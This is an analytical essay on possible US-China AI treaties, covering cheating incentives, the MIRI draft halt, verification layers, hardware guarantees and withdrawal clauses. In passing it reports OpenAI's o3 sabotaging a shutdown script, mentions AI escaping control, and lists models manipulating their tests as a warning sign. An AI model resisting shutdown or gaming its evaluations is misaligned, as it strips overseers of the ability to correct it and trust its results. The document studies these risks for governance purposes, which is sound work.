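If winning the race is worth 40 and cheating succeeds 30 per cent of the time, even certain detection does not deter cheating, because a cheater expects to gain more than it could lose. Halving the gain makes a deal possible with a 29 per cent chance of detection. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is easiest to defend if the gain is small, and Dodge and Hochberg's is easiest to defend if the gain is large and detection is poor.

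#### What would the winner gain?

Dodge and Hochberg treat advanced AI as a source of economic and military power for whoever controls it. But they also write that such systems are developing "a mind of their own", and cite an experiment in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs when researchers had not told it to allow the shutdown. If this is a serious danger, the first country to build a much more capable system might not be able to control it, which makes being first less valuable and restraint more attractive. Dodge and Hochberg conclude only that AI should not spread to adversaries. They do not explain why the United States could keep such systems under control while developing them as quickly as possible.

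Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, shows that the United States and China could have an incentive to sabotage each other rather than cooperate, even if neither government is unusually dishonest. In his one-round model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the result depends on the payoffs he assumes and on there being only one round.

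#### How does the gap affect the temptation?

A country that is close behind has a better chance of overtaking the leader in secret, so a deal needs better detection of cheating as the gap narrows. However, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in Lawfare in 2025 that a close race gives both sides more reason to call a truce, because neither can be confident of winning and both could reach powerful AI at about the same time. A narrower gap probably makes a deal more valuable to the United States and also makes cheating more tempting to China.

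The United States could also cheat, and with five times China's computing power it would have a better chance of succeeding. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the rule of law would prevent this. American courts, journalists and employees make a large secret programme harder to hide than it would be in China, but the United States has failed to declare biodefence projects and has restricted chemical inspections. Chinese negotiators would therefore want more than an assurance that American companies obey the law.

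#### Can inspectors see enough?

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Dodge and Hochberg think this is nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. Computing time, model weights and engineering talent, they write, are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". (They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

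They are right about a model's uses, but a treaty could limit training instead, and large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Their own plan also depends on tracking chips, including those already sold, and they admit that current controls leak. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. A treaty would face similar leaks, though inspectors could at least visit Chinese data centres if China consented.

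Detection gets harder as China makes more of its own chips, because Western sales records do not cover them. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the United States and its allies will control key technologies for another five to ten years. A government that wants strict export controls or a verifiable treaty would do better to start while that control lasts.

### China's record

China has kept some promises and evaded others. After joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium, then promised in 1996 not to help nuclear plants that were closed to inspectors. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking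 it. China also bought less than 60 per cent of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021, partly because of the pandemic.

The closest environmental precedent is more encouraging, since China closed illegal CFC-11 plants after foreign scientists traced the gas. But private companies owned those plants, whereas the government itself might run a secret AI project.

This record is a good reason to refuse an AI agreement that relies on China's word, but a weaker reason to refuse one with strong checks. The hacking agreement had no inspectors, and the CFC violation ended after outsiders detected it. China could also cite the American exit from the Iran deal as a reason to distrust the United States. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts this distrust and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She thinks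 restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, so inspections would have to satisfy sceptics on both sides.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

Even countries that agree to limit AI at home cannot easily keep out models whose weights a foreign developer has published. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but Italians could still download the company's R1 model and run it on their computers, or use it through another provider. Dodge and Hochberg report that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia added R1 to their services within days or weeks of its release.

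Chinese open-weight models are now common in American business. In a report covered by The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

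American downloadable models would reduce dependence on China, but they would be just as hard to recall as Chinese ones. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, which takes far too little computing power for a compute cap to prevent.

Downloadable models also limit how long one country can restrict a capability on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Dodge and Hochberg describe that capability as "not contained—only delayed". If downloadable Chinese models reach the same ability about seven months after American ones, a restriction like this is useful, but it gives defenders only about that long to fix their software.

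An agreement that limited dangerous abilities would therefore have to restrict the publication of models as well as their training. Brookings lists downloadable models among the issues the new dialogue needs to address. China would give up more than the United States, because free models have won its companies users abroad who might otherwise pay for American ones. But it would also gain something, since criminals and foreign governments can use its published models against Chinese targets. The restriction would also have to cover OpenAI, Meta and France's Mistral, which have all published weights. Otherwise users could switch to the most capable model that another country still allowed its companies to release.

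## Draft AI treaties: how they would deal with outsiders, cheats and departures

Nobody can recall AI models that people have already downloaded. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, would let people keep using them but forbid anyone to train them much further or build more capable ones. MIRI's researchers expect that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a halt that could last for decades.

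### A halt run by two countries

Any state could join, but an Executive Council made up at first of only the United States and China would run the agreement. The council decides by consensus, and either country can veto what the agreement's technical staff decide. Amendments bind every member once the council agrees on them. The main limits are:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | banned |
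| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ | banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ | allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve |
| Training with less than 10²² | free |
| Owning more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide | allowed only in declared and monitored sites |
| Research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | restricted or banned |

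The cap is low. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about four times as many operations as the cap allows, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They note that the 1922 naval treaty also required its members to scrap ships they already had.

Members would have 120 days to gather their chips into declared sites and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, which they would update every 90 days. They would also give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The rule would affect few, if any, private individuals, because its threshold is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger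 site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already find a site with 10,000 H100s, but expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each had a seat, other members elected the remaining ten, and most decisions needed only a majority. The newer draft's council of two can change the rules faster, but it has a serious drawback in that China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Any member may request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the council must approve it by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of the council. The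 newer draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own checks, using their intelligence services and everything the technical staff collect.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

A cap on operations limits what models can do only while developers need that many operations to do it, and they need fewer every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number required for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then need:

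| After | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 4 years | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |
| 5 years | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

At the faster rate, the computation needed to train the model falls below the 10²⁴-operation cap after just over two and a half years. By the end of the third year, 16 H100s could train the model in about eleven months, and the draft does not require anyone to register so few chips. A single discovery can also produce roughly two years' worth of ordinary progress at once. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

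If the council kept lowering the cap, it would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They would instead restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips, though they admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Work on specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

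Inspectors would enforce these restrictions mainly by keeping track of people. They would interview researchers, check where former AI researchers now work, and station auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier models. They accept that a few people working with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

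This part of the draft is outdated because it assumes that people do the research, whereas Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not find it obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research, so the draft concentrates on preventing new training. They warned that once models could do such work, an agreement would also have to control how people use them, which is harder to check. A treaty signed now would probably need those controls from the start.

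### Chips for members, force against outsiders

The draft rewards members mainly with access to chips. Members may buy chips from one another under supervision and keep running existing models, while outsiders can normally buy neither chips nor the machines that make them. In the ozone treaty, the trade penalty grew with each new member until countries were better off joining. A chip embargo could hurt outsiders from the first day because a few places control the supply, but only if those places take part. Taiwan's participation is hard to arrange because China claims it and few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which nuclear inspectors already work in Taiwan, although it is not formally a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

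Chipmaking machines face stricter rules than chips. Even a sale between two members needs the council's consent, because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. That would be a sensible precaution in any AI treaty that uses technology to attract members.

Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other country, some with benefits and some with pressure. They estimate that if only those two halted, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. The draft treaty therefore allows members to act against outsiders and cheats in steps, beginning with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail or there is no time for them, a member may take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and bombing data centres.

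A member needs credible evidence to attack, but not the council's permission. It has to explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or try to overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against its own strike.

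This could start a war. Scher and colleagues argue that frightened governments would consider force anyway, and that stating the conditions openly strengthens the deterrent and makes it harder to abuse. Their argument is fair for a small state with one illegal data centre, but much weaker for a country with nuclear weapons. A country outside the treaty also has not promised not to retaliate.

The draft's own precedents, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025, are also discouraging. Force may destroy a known site, but it can also deprive the attackers of inspections, their best source of information about other sites. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing and stayed away for almost four years. In November 2026, nuclear inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites in Iran.

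### Sovereignty, surveillance and lost benefits

France, home of the AI developer Mistral, would have to admit American and Chinese inspectors, close down part of its research and obey rules that only the United States and China could change. It could propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to adopt anything. Scher and colleagues answer that the arrangement reflects who holds power over AI, and that the council can admit other states with special leverage. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal and has kept almost all its members, but most of them never wanted a bomb, whereas many governments want advanced AI.

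Critics also fear that governments might abuse their new powers, since the draft would gather most AI chips in supervised sites and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but consider the present course more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. To limit abuse by governments, Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal authority, shared control and transparency. Their case for accepting the risk persuades only people who believe superintelligence could arrive fairly soon, because anyone who doubts that would see a sure increase in surveillance to prevent a remote danger.

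Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would also stop people from building useful AI, cause losses in industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They reply that no other industry would accept even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Most respondents gave a lower figure, though a much smaller chance of extinction could still justify a large sacrifice. They also assume that the halt would hold. If it collapsed after ten years, the members would have gone without the benefits and would still face the danger, though perhaps with better safety research.

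### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing work a country declares is what the country says it is, and that the country is not doing other work that it has failed to declare. They describe six layers of checks:

| Layer | What it could establish | Readiness |
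|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | what the chips have been doing, in the most detail | some features exist, but rivals would need designs they both trust |
| Devices that read the data passing between chips | whether the data fit the declared work | some versions could fit existing chips, but they need development and testing |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals, combined with repeating some of the work | whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | needs research, and secure computers that both sides trust |
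| Whistleblower programmes | violations of any kind, including hidden sites | could start soon, but with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | the same | could start soon, but with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | the same, without the other country's help | already in use, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also found that most technical verification methods need years of research. But inspectors could start visiting data centres at once, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Giving inspectors generous access can often make up for missing technology, but it worsens the trade-off between transparency and security, because foreign inspectors may learn more than whether the rules are being kept. To find undeclared computing,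 Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres.

Under the MIRI draft, chips that inspectors cannot check adequately must stay switched off. This gives their owners a strong reason to help develop better inspection methods, but it could also shut down a large part of the industry on the first day. Governments that want such a treaty would benefit from paying for research on these methods beforehand.

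Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, and several weak independent checks can together make detection likely. If three independent layers each have a one-in-three chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one will expose it is about 70 per cent. Whistleblowing and interviews are probably not fully independent, since both depend on whether the same people are willing to talk.

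### How much detection is enough?

How likely detection must be to deter cheating depends on what a cheat stands to gain. If a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 5 if inspectors catch it, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above two in three. At that point, the expected gain (10 × ⅓) equals the expected loss (5 × ⅔). The three weak layers together would be just enough to deter this state.

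If the rival learns of a secret project early, even when inspectors miss it, the rival drops its own restraint and keeps up, so successful cheating is worth only 2. A 29 per cent chance of being caught is then enough to deter cheating, because the expected gain (2 × 71 per cent) is about the same as the expected loss (5 × 29 per cent). Early warning can therefore make up for inspections that miss most violations.

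The same calculation can test the claim that special hardware would make an agreement more stable. A hardware-enabled guarantee is a secure processor attached to an AI chip. It could report what the chip has done or block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on this technology, compare agreements based on the two designs and conclude that reporting would probably be more stable, although blocking looks safer at first.

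Their reason is what happens when a safeguard fails. If one state defeats the blocking mechanism, its rival's chips still obey the rules, and the rival may need a long time to free them. The cheat's gain stays close to 10. With chips that only report, the rival can respond as soon as it sees a violation, which keeps the gain nearer to 2. With detection rates chosen for illustration:

| Design | Gain if cheating succeeds | Chance of stopping it | Expected result for the cheat |
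|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that report | 2 | 35% | −0.45 |
| Chips that block | 10 | 60% | +1.0 |

The blocking chips stop far more violations than the reporting chips, yet cheating is worthwhile only under the blocking chips. If they stopped 70 per cent of violations, they would deter cheating too. Hardware therefore makes an agreement more stable if its reports arrive quickly and both sides believe them, or if its locks are very hard to break. The chips in use today meet neither condition.

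Aarne and Petrie support their conclusion with a model of two rival countries. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an unrestrained race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth 0. The race ends in a catastrophe for both, also worth 0, with probability *c*. If the country that defects first would otherwise win with probability *p*, it has no reason to defect as long as

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

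If the rival can respond at once, *p* is close to 50 per cent between equal countries. A head start raises it. The agreement holds under these conditions:

| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*c*) | First defector's chance of winning (*p*) must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie are fairly optimistic because they consider the first row reasonable. In the last row, the agreement fails even with instant detection, because an even chance of winning is already too tempting. Fixing that would require a government to see less to gain from victory or more danger in the race, which no chip can bring about. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model also makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe.

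A country that is ahead has less reason to sign. If it thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race and values victory 1.5 times as much as the agreement, it prefers the agreement only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 17 per cent. The United States, with about five times China's computing power, may see itself in that position. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker country could offer concessions to make the agreement more valuable to the leader.

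Quick responses are also risky. Chips that only report their activity can be returned to forbidden work at any moment, so an agreement that depends on them could collapse within days, and a false alarm might be enough to trigger the collapse. Members would want a procedure for doubtful cases. The MIRI draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

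### Leaving early

Finke surveyed the exit terms of older treaties, mostly on weapons and the environment. None of them states what would have to happen for the treaty to have done its job and end. Their exit clauses mainly deal with members who want to leave before then. The notice periods in some of these treaties and in the two AI proposals are:

| Agreement | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 3 months |
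| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months |
| START I, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months |
| Paris climate agreement | 12 months, after an initial 3 years |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | 12 months, or longer if the member is at war |
| MIRI draft | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, ending no earlier than December 1936 |

Finke's four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, until then well behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts to build a data centre. Members need to be free of the agreement in time to stay ahead. He uses four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, although developers plan to take at least 12 months to build the largest new ones. The period would have to change if construction sped up, or if members could reliably detect in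 advance that an outsider was getting chips. It is short by ordinary standards, as only about 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau have a notice period of four months or less.

The MIRI draft's twelve-month withdrawal period protects the remaining members from the state that leaves. During that year, the departing state must send its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines abroad or destroy them. Afterwards, it is still subject to protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence. In Finke's scenario, twelve months would be far too long, because members would remain bound for eight months after the outsider had finished its data centre. But a four-month period would give the remaining members very little time to respond to a departing state that already had large data centres.

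A state that leaves to race ahead in AI is unlikely to give up its chips first. North Korea kept its nuclear technology when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A small country might comply under threat of attack, but the United States and China could hardly force each other to comply that way. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options that their draft leaves out. Each country could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the data centres could be located in third countries that would seize them if the owner withdrew.

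These devices could restrain even a great power, but they would also let each government shut down its main rival's AI industry. A country that secretly disabled its own switch would have the one-sided advantage that Aarne and Petrie warn about. Placing data centres in third countries avoids that weakness, but few governments would trust a third country with computers their armed forces depend on.

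### Ending a halt on purpose

A halt also needs some way to end if it succeeds. Finke considered several tests for deciding when to raise the cap and found problems with each:

- A period without AI accidents is easy to check but says little about more capable models, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause accidents deliberately.
- A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced far enough, but governments might not accept its verdict.
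- A joint international AI project could replace the race between companies, but a state whose participation was essential could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

He therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years and impose limits from the start, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Members could leave earlier if extraordinary events occurred.

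Five years may be too short. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI will soon do most of the research needed to make AI safe, as some companies hope, because early systems may be unable to solve the hardest problems and nobody may know whether to trust their answers. They would wait until researchers have solved such problems reliably for years and broadly agree that the methods work.

The two proposals also differ in what happens if the members disagree. Under Finke's plan, a member that wanted to race could reject every set of conditions, refuse an extension and wait for the fifth year to end. He suggests that if unanimity seemed unlikely, a chosen group of members could decide instead, but that group would surely include the United States and China. The MIRI draft has no end date, and its council can relax the limits only if both countries agree, so a cautious government in either could keep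 them in place indefinitely. This makes the draft safer once it is in force but harder to sign, since each government would be giving its rival a permanent veto over its own AI development.

### Warning signs instead of a halt

Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the United States and China agree on a list of warning signs and slow or pause certain kinds of AI development when those signs appear, rather than limit development in advance. Her examples include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models becoming better at manipulating their tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in computing power. The slowdown or pause would have to begin before a model acquired the dangerous ability itself.

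Such a pact would be easier to sign than a halt. The two governments would give up nothing at first, and a government that expects no warning signs would expect never to give up anything. They would not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. The pact would not need a worldwide ban on research or a threat to bomb outsiders. For the same reasons, it would offer less protection against a third country.

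The disagreement would return when a warning sign appeared. Whether a model is manipulating its tests is harder to settle than whether a training run exceeds 10²⁴ operations, and two governments could argue about it for months. The country that would lose more by stopping would have a strong reason to dispute the evidence, most of which would be inside its own companies. Wagman thinks independent evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed could help, but accepts that evaluators in American companies would not tell Washington what was happening in China. Each country would have to admit evaluators whom the other trusted.

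Scher and colleagues object to any plan to stop later, arguing that developers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will emerge and that in the meantime chips spread and governments may build secret data centres. Events in 2026 strengthen the objection. Negotiators would have to decide whether the share of Anthropic's coding done by Claude and the attack by OpenAI's agents already count as warning signs. If they do, the pact would require an immediate slowdown and be nearly as hard to sign as a speed limit. Otherwise, the signs that trigger a slowdown might come too late.

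The MIRI draft includes a gradual route that could serve either plan. The United States and China would first open hotlines between their AI officials and begin tracking chips. They would then tell each other about large training runs and where their data centres are, and test inspection methods together before accepting any cap. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is ready for the full treaty. The early steps would supply some of the evidence that a warning-sign pact needs, and would make a halt quicker to set up if both governments later wanted one.
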